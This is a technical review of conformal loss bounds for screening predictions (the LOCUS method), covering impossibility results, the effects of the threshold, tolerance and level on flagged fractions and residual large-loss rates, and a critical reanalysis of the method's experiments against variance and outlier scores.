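For the impossibility result mentioned earlier, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof for prediction sets, which carries over to losses.

For any house description x and any loss, say ten million dollars, there could be a second population identical to the real one except that one case in a million is a house with description x and a loss of ten million. If the features vary continuously, no other house matches x exactly, so a house at x in the second population always has that loss. A method that is valid at every input in every population must therefore give a bound of at least ten million at x, with probability at least 90%.

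A calibration sample of 8,645 sales from the second population has a 99.1% chance of containing no such house. A sample without one looks just like a sample from the real population, so the method must give a bound of ten million almost as often on the real population. The difference in frequency shrinks to zero as the extra house is made rarer, and the same argument works for a loss of any size. The bound at x is therefore infinite with probability at least 90%.

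This holds in every population with continuous features. Capping the losses doesn't help much. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives a version for outcomes with a limited range. If losses are at most $1 million, this version implies that the bound must average at least $900,000 at every input.

One trivial method does meet the requirement. It ignores the data and sets each bound to infinity with probability 90% and to zero otherwise. The rule then accepts a random tenth of the inputs, and the residual rate is 30%, the same as with no screening. This does not contradict the theorem that validity at every input keeps the residual rate below α, because the theorem applies to a bound that is valid once it has been computed, and the random bound is valid only on average over its draws. Averaging over calibration samples creates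 the same problem. A bound can be valid at x on average and still be too low for some samples, and the rule is most likely to accept x with those samples.

The impossibility comes from having to allow for the lone disastrous house. A user can rule it out by assuming that similar houses have similar loss distributions. Assuming a consistent loss model also rules it out, but indirectly.

### What a user can have instead

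One compromise is to require validity on average within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Running the method at level αδ achieves this, since a group of that size can't have a failure rate above αδ/δ = α. For α = 10% and δ = 15.8%, the level would be 1.58%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can produce much shorter prediction intervals on average than this crude approach does. For flagging, the approach is somewhat circular, because a lower level raises the bounds and shrinks the accepted group.

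Guarantees are easier to get for groups fixed in advance. The user computes a separate conformal quantile for each group from that group's calibration cases, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − α within each group. In the example with the reversed loss model, if the user had treated the 8% of bad houses as a separate group, their bounds would have been at least 200,000 dollars, and the rule would have flagged them all. The bound for the other houses would have been 57,600 dollars, so the rule would have accepted them, with a residual rate of 6.1%. However, the user must know the right groups beforehand and have enough calibration cases in each.

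Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, such as all sufficiently large neighbourhoods of similar inputs. Their method computes a quantile for each group and gives each input the largest quantile among the groups that contain it. This works well if the family of groups is simple relative to the sample size, but if the family is too complex, the method is no better than lowering α.

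*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) limits how unevenly the failures are spread. It averages the failure rate over inputs near each point, and its main procedure controls the root mean square of these local rates, with an exact guarantee for finite samples. If the root mean square is 10%, the local rate can exceed 30% for at most a ninth of inputs, compared with up to a third if only the ordinary average is 10%.

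For the residual rate, the most relevant group is the accepted cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that coverage holds among selected cases if the quantile comes only from calibration cases that the same rule would select, and if that rule treats the new case and the calibration cases alike. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) also calibrates on a chosen subset for this purpose.

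To apply this, a LOCUS user could use D₁ to pick out a region of apparently safe houses, then calibrate on the D₂ houses in that region. Within the region, the bounds would fail in at most 10% of cases. Accepting only the houses whose new bounds are within the tolerance is a second selection, so the ceiling on the residual rate becomes α divided by the share of the region that passes. If 95% passes, the ceiling is 10.5%, compared with 63% for the house-price rule above.

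## How do the flagged fraction and the rate of large losses change with the settings?

A user can make the rule accept more inputs by raising the threshold λ while keeping the tolerance τ fixed, raising τ and letting λ rise with it, or raising the level α. All three reduce the flagged fraction, but they affect the rate of large losses differently.

| Change | Acceptance rate | Joint large-loss rate | Residual large-loss rate |
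|---|---|---|---|
| Raise λ, keep τ and α | rises | rises | can go either way |
| Raise τ with λ = τ, keep α | rises | can go either way | can go either way |
| Raise α with λ = τ, keep τ | rises | rises | can go either way, but rises if the loss model is right |

A higher λ keeps every input that the rule already accepted and may add others, so the number of accepted inputs and the number of large losses among them can't fall. A higher α has the same effect, because it lowers the conformal quantile t and with it every bound, or leaves them unchanged.

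Raising the tolerance also makes the rule accept more inputs, but some losses stop counting as large. In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, the rule accepted 400 cases, 20 of which had large losses. Suppose the user raises the tolerance from $70,000 to $90,000, and the rule accepts another 100 cases, 10 of which have losses above $90,000. If 12 of the original 20 large losses were between $70,000 and $90,000, only 18 accepted cases now have large losses, and both rates fall. If only three were in that range, 27 accepted cases have large losses, and both rates rise.

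### Why the residual rate can fall as the threshold rises

The residual rate is a ratio, and a higher λ raises both its numerator and its denominator. Starting again from 20 large losses in 400 accepted cases, suppose a higher λ admits 100 more. If 10 of those have large losses, the residual rate goes from 5% to 6%. If only two do, it drops to 4.4%. In general,

new rate = w × old rate + (1 − w) × rate among the newly accepted,

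where w is the old acceptance rate divided by the new one. The residual rate therefore rises only if the newly accepted cases are worse than the average of those already accepted.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses this weighted average to study language models that may decline to answer scientific questions. It calls a confidence score rank-calibrated if, for any two cut-offs, the average loss of the cases between them is at least as high as that of the cases above the higher one. With such a score, a stricter threshold can't raise the error rate among the answers given. The condition depends only on the order of the cases, so the scores can be badly wrong as probabilities.

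Even accurate loss bounds may not satisfy this condition. Suppose half of the houses have a true 90th-percentile loss of 40,000 dollars but, because their losses have a long tail, an 8% chance of a loss above 70,000. The other half have a 90th percentile of 60,000 and a 1% chance of a loss above 70,000. With exact bounds and λ = 50,000, the rule accepts only the first half, and the residual rate is 8%. At λ = 65,000, it accepts every house, and the rate falls to 4.5%.

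If the bounds are exact, raising λ above τ never gives a lower residual rate than the default λ = τ. Every house with a bound above τ has a chance of a large loss greater than α, while the houses accepted at the default average at most α. Under the default rule, no increase in α lowers the residual rate if the loss model is right. The rule then accepts the inputs with p(x) ≤ α, so each increase admits only inputs that are riskier than all those accepted before.

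An order that is right for the population as a whole can also be wrong within a particular group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low, on five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more. Accuracy in the group where it was initially lowest rose steadily on only one data set, from 65% to 75% by the time the classifier answered only half of all cases. On three data sets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize hair colour in photographs, it fell because the more confident predictions within that group were more often wrong.

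Jones and colleagues also give a condition under which accuracy moves in only one direction as the confidence threshold rises. They define a case's margin as the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Suppose the margins have a symmetric distribution whose cumulative probability has a concave logarithm below the mean, as a normal distribution does. Then raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy with no abstention is at least 50%, and decreases it otherwise. For normal margins with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, accuracy is 69% with no abstention and 82% when the classifier answers only at a confidence of 1 or more. With mean −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%.

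A loss bound should be less prone to this problem than a classifier's own confidence, because it comes from a model of the predictor's actual losses. If the predictor is confidently wrong about some group, its losses in D₁ will be large for that group. But the loss model can only predict these losses if the input's features identify the group and D₁ contains enough of its members.

### An example where the residual rate stays at 2.5%

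Suppose the loss at each house is exponential with scale s(x), where s(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in units of 100,000 dollars. Suppose also that the loss model is right and the calibration sample is large. At α = 10% the bound is then 2.303 s(x), and the default rule accepts a house if s(x) ≤ τ/2.303. The table shows the effect of raising the tolerance.

| Tolerance τ | Large losses with no screening | Flagged fraction | Residual rate | Joint rate |
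|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.7% | 78.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 56.6% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Between τ = 0.5 and τ = 2, the tolerance determines how many houses go to review and has no effect on the residual rate. To see why, let c = τ/ln(1/α) be the largest accepted scale. A house with scale s has a large loss with probability exp(−τ/s), so

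residual rate = (1/c) ∫₀ᶜ exp(−τ/s) ds = ∫₀¹ α^(1/v) dv,

where v = s/c. The tolerance has dropped out, and at α = 10% the integral is 0.0254. The houses just inside the cut-off (v = 1) have a 10% chance of a large loss, those with half that scale have a 1% chance, and those with a quarter of it have a 0.01% chance. Most accepted houses are therefore much safer than the limit of 10%, which is why their average is about a quarter of α.

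The cancellation occurs in this example because the chance of a large loss depends only on the ratio of the tolerance to the scale, and the scales are spread evenly starting from zero. Doubling the tolerance therefore doubles the largest accepted scale and leaves the mix of ratios among accepted houses unchanged. The cancellation ends above τ = 2.303, where the rule accepts every house and a higher tolerance only makes large losses rarer.

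The residual rate is also constant if the density of the scales rises in proportion to s. It is then 4.1%, because more of the accepted houses are near the cut-off than with an even spread.

The level α, by contrast, changes both the workload and the residual rate. The next table keeps the tolerance at 1, and its second column gives the threshold that would produce the same decisions if α stayed at 10%.

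| α with λ = 1 | Equivalent λ with α = 10% | Flagged fraction | Residual rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 78.3% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.77 | 66.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 56.6% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.43 | 37.9% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1.91 | 16.9% | 11.0% | 9.2% |

Each row has two equivalent settings because, in the exponential model, changing α multiplies every bound by the same factor. The houses stay in the same order, so changing α or λ moves the rule along the same curve. If the loss model's shape varies between inputs, changing α can reorder them, so α and λ can give different curves. For example, one King County house had a larger bound than another at α = 50% but a smaller one at α = 10%.

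If λ rises to 2 while α stays at 10%, the joint rate reaches 10.3%. The joint rate can therefore exceed the theorem's 10% limit when the threshold is above the tolerance, even if the loss model is perfect.

### When the pattern breaks down

The tolerance and the level can have quite different effects when the scales are spread differently. Suppose half the houses have a scale of 0.2 and the other half a scale of 1, so that the bounds at α = 10% are 0.46 and 2.30. For any tolerance between those two values, the rule accepts the first half and flags the second. The flagged fraction stays at 50%, while the residual rate falls from 8.2% at τ = 0.5 to 0.7% at τ = 1 and almost zero at τ = 2. Once the tolerance is just above 2.30, the flagged fraction drops to zero and the residual rate rises to 5%. In this example the tolerance mostly affects the residual rate, the opposite of the first example.

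In the same population, changing α may have no effect on the decisions. With τ = 1, every α from 1% to 36% gives the same decisions, so a user who tightened α from 30% to 5% would get a much stronger joint guarantee but accept exactly the same houses.

A third possibility is that no house is very safe. If the scales are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the lowest bound at α = 10% is 1.15, so the rule flags everything at τ = 1. At τ = 1.2 it accepts 4.2% of houses, with a residual rate of 9.5%, because all the accepted houses are close to the limit. At τ = 2 it accepts 73.7%, and the residual rate falls to 5.6%. So when the rule accepts almost nothing, the loss model may be correct, in a population where few predictions are safe enough.

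### The default rule on 13 data sets

Barreto and colleagues ran the default rule at α = 10% on the 13 data sets from their coverage check, again 30 times each. They used both loss models, with and without the adjustment for sparse data. They split the cases into 40% for training, 40% for building the bounds, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The predictor was a random forest that averaged 300 decision trees, and the loss was the absolute error.

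The experiments use a tolerance τ that about 30% of losses exceed, which makes the data sets more comparable. For house prices, this tolerance was chosen separately from the 70,000 dollars in the paper's illustration. According to the main text, 30% of the validation losses exceed τ, but according to an appendix, τ is the 70th percentile of the test losses.

Under the second account, 30% of the test cases have large losses by construction. Under the first, that share would vary between runs, typically by about six percentage points on concrete, which has about 103 test cases, and by about one point on the wave-energy data, which has 5,400. The joint guarantee allows the user to choose the tolerance after seeing the data, so it holds under either account. But a real user could not set the tolerance from the losses of cases still awaiting a decision.

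The table gives the results without the adjustment for sparse data. The figures are medians over runs, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Data set | BART: accepted | BART: residual rate | Network: accepted | Network: residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy | 5.3% | 4.3% (1.7–8.1) | 52.9% | 2.3% (2.0–3.1) |
| Superconductivity | 28.3% | 2.5% (1.4–3.2) | 34.6% | 3.0% (2.0–4.1) |
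| Medical spending | 4.7% | 2.6% (0–6.7) | 33.1% | 5.3% (4.0–6.8) |
| Bike | 28.0% | 1.6% (0.7–2.4) | 15.5% | 2.2% (0.7–4.4) |
| House prices | 15.8% | 5.0% (3.5–7.0) | 14.0% | 4.9% (2.9–6.9) |
| Protein | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–0) | 11.2% | 3.9% (2.3–5.2) |
| Airfoil | 6.3% | 0.0% (0–11.5) | 2.6% | 7.1% (0–30.7) |
| Electric | 1.8% | 4.2% (0–20.5) | 0.7% | 16.7% (0–37.3) |
| Concrete | 0.5% | 0.0% (0–65.0) | 0.0% | 100% (100–100) |
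| Cycle | 0.0% | 33.3% (2.5–86.7) | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–0) |
| Star | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–80.0) | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–60.0) |
| Red wine | 0.0% | 10.0% (0–80.0) | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–69.4) |
| White wine | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–28.3) | 0.0% | 0.0% (0–68.1) |

(The appendix describes the figures as averages, but the captions call them medians, and the captions must be right. With BART on red wine, the 95th percentile of the acceptance rate was 5.7%, so the average over 30 runs couldn't have been 0.0%.)

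Each loss model has a median acceptance rate of 0.0% on five data sets, so in at least half the runs on those sets the rule sent all or nearly all of the test cases to review. The highest acceptance rate is 52.9%, with almost half the cases still flagged.

Much of that review would be unnecessary. On house prices with BART, the rule flags 84.2% of houses. Of every 100 houses, about 70 have losses within the tolerance, but the rule accepts only 15 of these and flags the other 55 unnecessarily. Those 55 make up roughly two thirds of the flagged houses. With the network on wave energy, about 39% of the flagged inputs are flagged unnecessarily.

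In the exponential example at τ = 0.55, 30% of losses are large, as in the experiments, and the rule accepts 24% of houses. Only five of the 26 combinations of data set and loss model clearly do better, and most do far worse.

When both loss models accept nothing, it may be because no input is safe enough at this tolerance. That seems likely for star, where the bounds hardly separate good cases from bad. A different threshold accepts about 70% of star cases, but 29% of those still have large losses. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found the same pattern in detectors of abnormal machine sounds, where every rule with a guarantee accepted almost nothing at allowed error rates of up to 20% because the scores were weak. This explanation doesn't work for protein, where BART accepted nothing but the network accepted 11.2% of cases with a residual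 rate of 3.9%.

### Are the residual rates near the target?

The median residual rate is at or below the 10% target in 23 of the 26 combinations. The exceptions are BART on cycle and the network on electric and concrete. Barreto and colleagues describe the rates as close to the target on nearly all data sets, which is slightly different from being at or below it.

However, many of these medians come from very few accepted cases. The 26 combinations fall into two clear groups. In one group of 11, the rule accepted at least about 74 test cases in a typical run. The median residual rates in this group are between 1.6% and 5.3%, well below 10%, and the 95th percentiles are no higher than 8.1%. This is good evidence that the default rule can keep large losses rare.

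In the other 15, a typical run accepted at most about 18 cases and often none. The residual rate can only be 0% or 100% when the rule accepts one case, and it is undefined when the rule accepts none. The 100% for the network on concrete probably comes from a single run, because the 95th percentile of the acceptance rate is still zero. With the adjustment for sparse data, BART on protein and the network on cycle have no residual rate. Rates of 0% in this group are no more reliable than rates of 100%. If the true rate were 5%, a run with ten accepted cases would show no large losses 60% of the time.

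Sample size also accounts for much of the difference in the bracketed ranges. On house prices, BART accepts about 341 test houses per run. If the true residual rate were 5%, chance alone would put the middle 90% of runs between about 3.1% and 6.9%, close to the reported range of 3.5% to 7.0%.

Abdaljalil and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. With n accepted cases, the observed rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula requires 738 accepted cases. This is far more than necessary when the true rate is low. For rates near 5%, a normal approximation suggests that about 73 would be enough. The electric data set has 1,000 test cases, and BART accepted about 18 of them. At that acceptance rate, even 73 accepted cases would require a test set of roughly 4,000.

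In the 11 combinations with enough accepted cases, the acceptance rate varies elevenfold while the residual rate stays between 1.6% and 5.3%. This resembles the exponential example, where the workload changed a lot and the residual rate was a fraction of α. But these rates come from different data sets and loss models. Barreto and colleagues ran the default rule at only one tolerance and one level per data set, so their results can't show how the residual rate changes with either setting.

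### The same settings with a different loss model

Changing the loss model alone can change the flagged fraction more than any reasonable change to the settings would. On wave energy, with the same type of predictor, the same α and the same rule for setting τ, the acceptance rate is 5.3% with BART and 52.9% with the network. On medical spending, the rates are 4.7% and 33.1%. The network does worse on bike, where it accepts 15.5% and BART accepts 28.0%.

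A coverage check wouldn't have revealed any of this, since on wave energy the bounds held for 89.9% of test cases with BART and 89.8% with the network. The network accepted more cases there and still had a lower residual rate, with large losses in 2.3% of accepted cases against 4.3% for BART. On medical spending it also accepted more cases, but its residual rate was higher, at 5.3% against 2.6%, so the choice between the two models depends on how much reviews and mistakes cost.

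The adjustment for sparse data has a smaller effect. It lowered both the acceptance rate and the residual rate on all six data sets where the network accepted more than 10% of cases. On the superconductivity data set, for example, the acceptance rate fell from 34.6% to 29.2% and the residual rate from 3.0% to 2.3%. A stricter threshold might have done the same, so these figures alone don't show that the adjustment flags the right cases.

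A loss model can produce a poor acceptance rate even if it ranks every input correctly. In the exponential example with scales between 0 and 1, suppose the loss model pulls its estimates towards the middle, giving 0.25 + 0.5 s(x) instead of s(x). After calibration, the bound is 2.20 times the estimated scale and still holds in 90% of cases. The lowest bound is now 0.55, so the rule flags every house at τ = 0.5, whereas with the correct model it would accept 21.7%. At τ = 2 it accepts every house, including the 13.1% it would flag with the correct model.

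Because the order is intact, a different threshold fixes this. At τ = 0.5, setting λ to 0.79 accepts the same houses as the correct model does. Something similar may explain BART's failure on protein, because the two loss models leave nearly equal residual rates (23.9% and 23.6%) when about 70% of cases are accepted.

If the inputs are ranked in the wrong order, changing the threshold won't fix the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about classifiers in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compare a classifier's accuracy at each acceptance rate with that of an ideal rule that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. They attribute the shortfall to five sources: noise in the outcomes, limits of the predictor, errors in the ranking, sampling variation, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Rescaling the confidence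 scores does little to reduce the shortfall because it rarely changes the ranking.

With an exponential loss model, the calibration step in LOCUS multiplies every bound by the same number, which keeps their order. It can change how many inputs the default rule accepts, but not the residual rate at a given acceptance rate. To lower that residual rate, the user needs a better predictor or a loss model that orders the inputs better.

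Noise limits how low the flagged fraction and the rate of large losses can be together. In the exponential example with τ = 1, 85.1% of losses are within the tolerance, so a rule based on the actual losses could accept 85.1% of houses and let no large losses through. A rule based only on the exact loss distribution at each house, which accepts the safest 85.1%, has a residual rate of 11.5%.

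## Does a loss bound sort inputs better than a variance or an outlier score?

In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, a loss bound usually sorts inputs better than either score, but its lead over the variance score is smaller than their figures suggest. A loss bound requires extra labelled cases and a model of the losses, so it is worth using only if it sorts inputs better than simpler scores do. One such score is the *label variance*, which measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same description. Another is an *outlier score*, which measures how unusual the description is. Barreto and colleagues compute their outlier score with an Isolation Forest, which cuts the data at random values of random features and counts an input as unusual if only a few cuts separate it from the rest.

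### A predictor can be badly wrong where outcomes hardly vary

For squared error, the expected loss at x has two parts:

E[(Y − g(x))² | X = x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − g(x))²,

where f(x) is the true average outcome at x and σ²(x) is the label variance. The second part is the predictor's misfit, which the variance leaves out.

Suppose house prices in one neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 15,000 dollars, but the predictor overestimates them by 80,000 dollars on average. In another neighbourhood the standard deviation is 50,000 dollars and the predictor is right on average. If prices are normally distributed, the error exceeds 70,000 dollars for 75% of houses in the first neighbourhood and 16% in the second. Yet if inputs were accepted in order of increasing variance, the first neighbourhood would be accepted before the second.

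Variance is the right score under squared error with a fixed penalty c for each rejection, provided the predictor has no misfit. In *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) prove that the best combination of predictor and rule in this setting predicts the conditional mean f(x) and accepts x if the conditional variance σ²(x) ≤ c. A fixed predictor g has expected loss σ²(x) + (f(x) − g(x))² at x, so the best rule for g compares this whole sum with c.

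Denis and colleagues estimate the variance by fitting a model to the predictor's squared errors on its own training cases, where errors tend to be smaller than on new cases. If they fitted the model to errors on new cases, it would estimate the whole expected squared error, including the part due to misfit, so it would already be a simple loss model.

Barreto and colleagues fit a straight line and a nearest-neighbour average to the same curved data. The label variance is the same for both predictors because it doesn't depend on the predictor, but the loss bound rises where the line misses the curve. Measuring disagreement between several fitted models can also miss this kind of error, because the models may all be wrong in the same direction. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty that comes from the model rather than from noise, argues that this bias matters as much as variance. It shows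 that the regularization commonly used in neural networks can distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true function.

### Six houses

The table lists six King County houses from the LOCUS paper, with amounts in dollars. The tolerance is $70,000, so the first three predictions are bad and the last three are fine.

| Loss | Estimated standard deviation of price | Isolation Forest | Loss bound at α = 10% |
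|---|---|---|---|
| 1,208,360 | 104,750 | flag | 1,276,520 |
| 551,480 | 104,070 | accept | 554,590 |
| 187,830 | 17,150 | flag | 188,920 |
| 12,970 | 31,170 | accept | 67,210 |
| 11,910 | 25,100 | flag | 43,580 |
| 2,850 | 76,950 | flag | 67,930 |

The third house has the lowest standard deviation of the six, so a variance cut-off that flags it also flags the other five. The loss bound sorts all six correctly, while the Isolation Forest accepts a house with an error of $551,480 and flags two of the three good predictions.

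These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. They are probably hand-picked, since all three large losses fall within 6% of their bounds, which would be unlikely in a random sample.

Barreto and colleagues attribute the third error to misfit, and the numbers partly support this. The loss bound at α = 50%, which estimates the median loss, is $38,640 for this house. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard deviation of $17,150 allows a median error of at most about $24,300 around the true average. If both estimates are right, the predictor must be off by at least $21,000 on average for such houses. But the standard deviation is quite likely too low because of how they estimated it.

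### The comparison at 70% acceptance

For each score, Barreto and colleagues chose a threshold on the validation sample to accept about 70% of cases, then counted large losses among the accepted test cases. Accepting cases at random would give a residual rate of 30%. The table shows medians over 30 runs for eight of the 13 data sets, using the version of LOCUS without the adjustment for sparse data.

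| Data set | Isolation Forest | Variance | Bound, BART | Bound, network | Accepted by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy | 34.8% | 23.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 79.4% |
| House prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| Superconductivity | 24.0% | 25.8% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 82.4% |
| Bike | 30.1% | 28.4% | 20.1% | 22.6% | 88.2% |
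| Protein | 28.0% | 27.4% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 73.1% |
| Cycle | 28.9% | 29.7% | 27.5% | 28.7% | 92.2% |
| Star | 29.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 73.0% |

With the adjustment, the network's rate on wave energy is 8.8%. On the star data set, no score does much better than chance, and on cycle, the best bound improves on the Isolation Forest by only 1.4 points. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes the bounds as substantially better than both other scores on every data set.

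A larger problem is that the scores accepted different shares of cases (last column). The variance score accepted up to 92% on these data sets, while the others accepted between 70% and 77%. If 70% of predictions are good, a rule that accepts nearly everything has a residual rate near 30% however well it sorts. Rabanser and Papernot give the limit for a perfect ordering. If a share a of all predictions is good and the rule accepts a larger share c, its accuracy on the accepted cases is at most a/c. On wave energy, the variance score accepted 88.1% of cases, so its residual rate couldn't be lower than 1 − 0.70/0.881 = 20.5%. Its actual rate of 23.0% was close to that limit.

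A fairer test compares the scores at the same acceptance rate. Of every 100 wave-energy cases, the network's bound accepts about 71, including six large losses, and flags 29, including 24 large losses. To match the variance score's acceptance rate, a user could accept another 17 or 18 of the flagged cases at random. The residual rate would then be about 23.2%, slightly worse than the variance score's 23.0%. Choosing those cases in order of their bounds should do better than choosing at random, but no way of choosing them can get the rate below 20.5%. The large gap in the table is therefore mostly a difference in acceptance rates, and it doesn't show which score sorts the wave-energy cases better.

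On house prices, the same calculation gives a rate of 23.6% for the network's bound and 26.6% for the variance score, both at the variance score's acceptance rate. On medical spending, the rates are 19.9% and 24.8%. Across all 13 data sets, the network's bound does better than the variance score on nine despite the lottery, about equally well on three and worse on concrete. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate tables, but they suggest that the advantage is real on most data sets.

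Barreto and colleagues don't explain why the variance score accepted so many cases. The validation and test cases come from the same population, so the chosen threshold must have accepted far more than 70% of the validation cases too. A coarse grid of candidate thresholds or many inputs with equal scores could cause this.

### The variance score was not really a variance

Barreto and colleagues estimated the variance with a standard formula, the average of Y² minus the square of the average of Y, using a separate neural network for each term. However, they trained both networks to minimize the mean absolute error, which leads a network to predict the median instead of the mean.

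The formula doesn't work with medians. If an outcome Y is always positive, such as a price in dollars, squaring keeps its values in the same order, so the median of Y² is the square of the median of Y. Perfectly trained networks would therefore give a variance of zero at every input.

The experiments standardize the outcomes, so their overall average is zero. This helps only near that average. The formula gives 45% of the true variance for a normally distributed outcome centred on the overall average, 10% for one centred one standard deviation away, and almost nothing at two standard deviations. The score for an expensive house would then consist mostly of the networks' fitting errors. A properly estimated variance might have done considerably better, so we can't tell from these experiments how much a loss bound improves on one.

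The Isolation Forest results are also odd. On house prices, medical spending and wave energy, accepting the supposedly ordinary inputs gave a higher rate of large losses than accepting inputs at random. About 18% of the flagged houses had large losses, against 35% of the accepted ones. Unusual houses may be easier to price, though one would expect mansions to be harder. A reversed sign would produce the same pattern. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the Isolation Forest gives lower scores to more unusual inputs, so a rule that accepts low scores would accept the outliers. The paper doesn't give enough detail to rule out this error.

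### The best order is by the chance of a large loss

If the aim is to limit large losses, the ideal score is the exceedance probability p(x). Suppose a rule accepts some houses with p(x) = 20% and flags equally many with p(x) = 5%. Swapping the two groups keeps the number of flagged houses the same and reduces the number of large losses among accepted ones. Such swaps can improve any rule except one that accepts inputs in order of p(x), starting with the lowest.

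Bai and Jin prove a large-sample version of this for their own procedures. If every accepted case is worth the same, ranking cases by expected risk lets a user accept the most cases within a given risk limit. When a large loss is scored 1 and any other loss 0, as before, that expected risk is p(x). If cases differ in value, the best order also depends on their value. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) has a related result for classifiers that may abstain. Ranking inputs by total predicted uncertainty, measured with the loss that matches the task, minimizes the average loss over all rejection rates. A general-purpose uncertainty score may not give the same order.

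A loss bound at a fixed level doesn't quite give the order of p(x) either, because it ranks inputs by a quantile of the loss. The fourth and last houses in the table above are the pair whose order reverses between α = 10% and α = 50%. A tolerance of 20,000 dollars lies between their estimated median losses, so the fourth house would have more than an even chance of a large loss and the last house less. The last house would therefore be safer at that tolerance, but the bound at α = 10% ranks it as riskier.

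### Tuning the level gives a better order than tuning the threshold

A user who wants to accept more inputs can raise λ and keep α fixed, or raise α and keep λ = τ. The second approach ranks inputs by 1 − F(τ | x), the loss model's estimate of p(x). As shown earlier, the rule with λ = τ accepts x when this estimate is at most 1 − t. Raising α lowers t and raises that limit, so inputs are accepted in order of their estimated p(x), lowest first. The conformal correction sets the cut-off but does not affect the order.

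If the user raises λ instead, t stays fixed, and the rule accepts x when

1 − F(λ | x) ≤ 1 − t.

This limits the chance of a loss above λ, not above τ. The two approaches agree when λ = τ and, as shown earlier, at every λ under the exponential loss model. But the default rule at α = 10% accepts far fewer than 70% of inputs on every data set, so reaching 70% requires a λ above the tolerance τ. The rule then ranks inputs by their chance of a loss well above the one the user cares about.

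Barreto and colleagues ran both versions and describe the results as similar. The largest difference is on medical spending with BART, where the residual rate was 15.7% with λ tuned and 14.0% with α tuned. Part of this difference again comes from how many cases were accepted, which was 73.1% with λ tuned and 71.1% with α tuned. Accepting another two percentage points of cases at random would raise the residual rate with α tuned to about 15.5%.

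Tuning α gave the lower residual rate in 20 of the 26 combinations of data set and loss model, mostly by less than one point. Both versions had the same median acceptance rate in five combinations. Tuning α lowered the residual rate by 0.1 to 0.8 points in four of these five and raised it by 0.1 points in the other. These results agree with the theory, but the gain is small, probably because inputs with a high 90th percentile of loss usually also have a high chance of exceeding the tolerance.

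Since only p(x) matters for the order, a user with one fixed tolerance τ could skip the loss distribution and train a classifier to predict whether the loss will exceed τ. This is the most direct alternative to the loss bound, and Barreto and colleagues didn't test it. But a loss model works for any tolerance, and it learns from the size of each loss rather than only from whether the loss exceeded τ.

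### When a separate loss model has something to add

Some predictors already provide an estimate of their own loss. For example, a classifier that gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of default implies an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies when a separately trained loss predictor can improve on this estimate.

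Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of default for a group of applicants, but half of them default 5% of the time and the other half 35% of the time. The prediction and its implied loss of 0.16 are both right on average, but the true expected loss is 0.07 in the first half and 0.25 in the second. A loss predictor that can tell the two halves apart will detect this difference.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that such failures are the only source of improvement. A classifier is *multicalibrated* if its probabilities are right within every group in some large collection, not just overall. A loss predictor that reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate by a identifies a multicalibration violation of at least a/2. Conversely, a violation of size b, suitably weighted, yields a loss predictor that reduces that error by at least b². The weighting matters because some violations don't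 affect the loss. For example, at a predicted probability of one half, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the applicant defaults.

The tests used six kinds of classifier on two data sets, one about credit default and the other about bank marketing. The gain from loss predictors was larger for poorly calibrated classifiers, such as naive Bayes, and negligible for random forests, logistic regression and neural networks, which were well calibrated.

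The predictor in the LOCUS experiments was also a random forest, but this finding doesn't carry over directly. A probability of default determines the variance of the outcome, but a predicted price does not, so a price predictor has no built-in estimate of its loss. One could estimate the loss from the spread of prices within the forest's trees, but Barreto and colleagues compared their bounds with separate networks, so it is unknown whether the bounds would beat the forest's own estimate.

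A model's stated uncertainty is more useful on some tasks than on others. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) asked language models to predict molecular properties and give a standard deviation for each prediction. Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest stated uncertainty gave the best language model a clear lead in accuracy on the lipophilicity data set. On two other data sets, a classical method was just as accurate once it had 30 examples.

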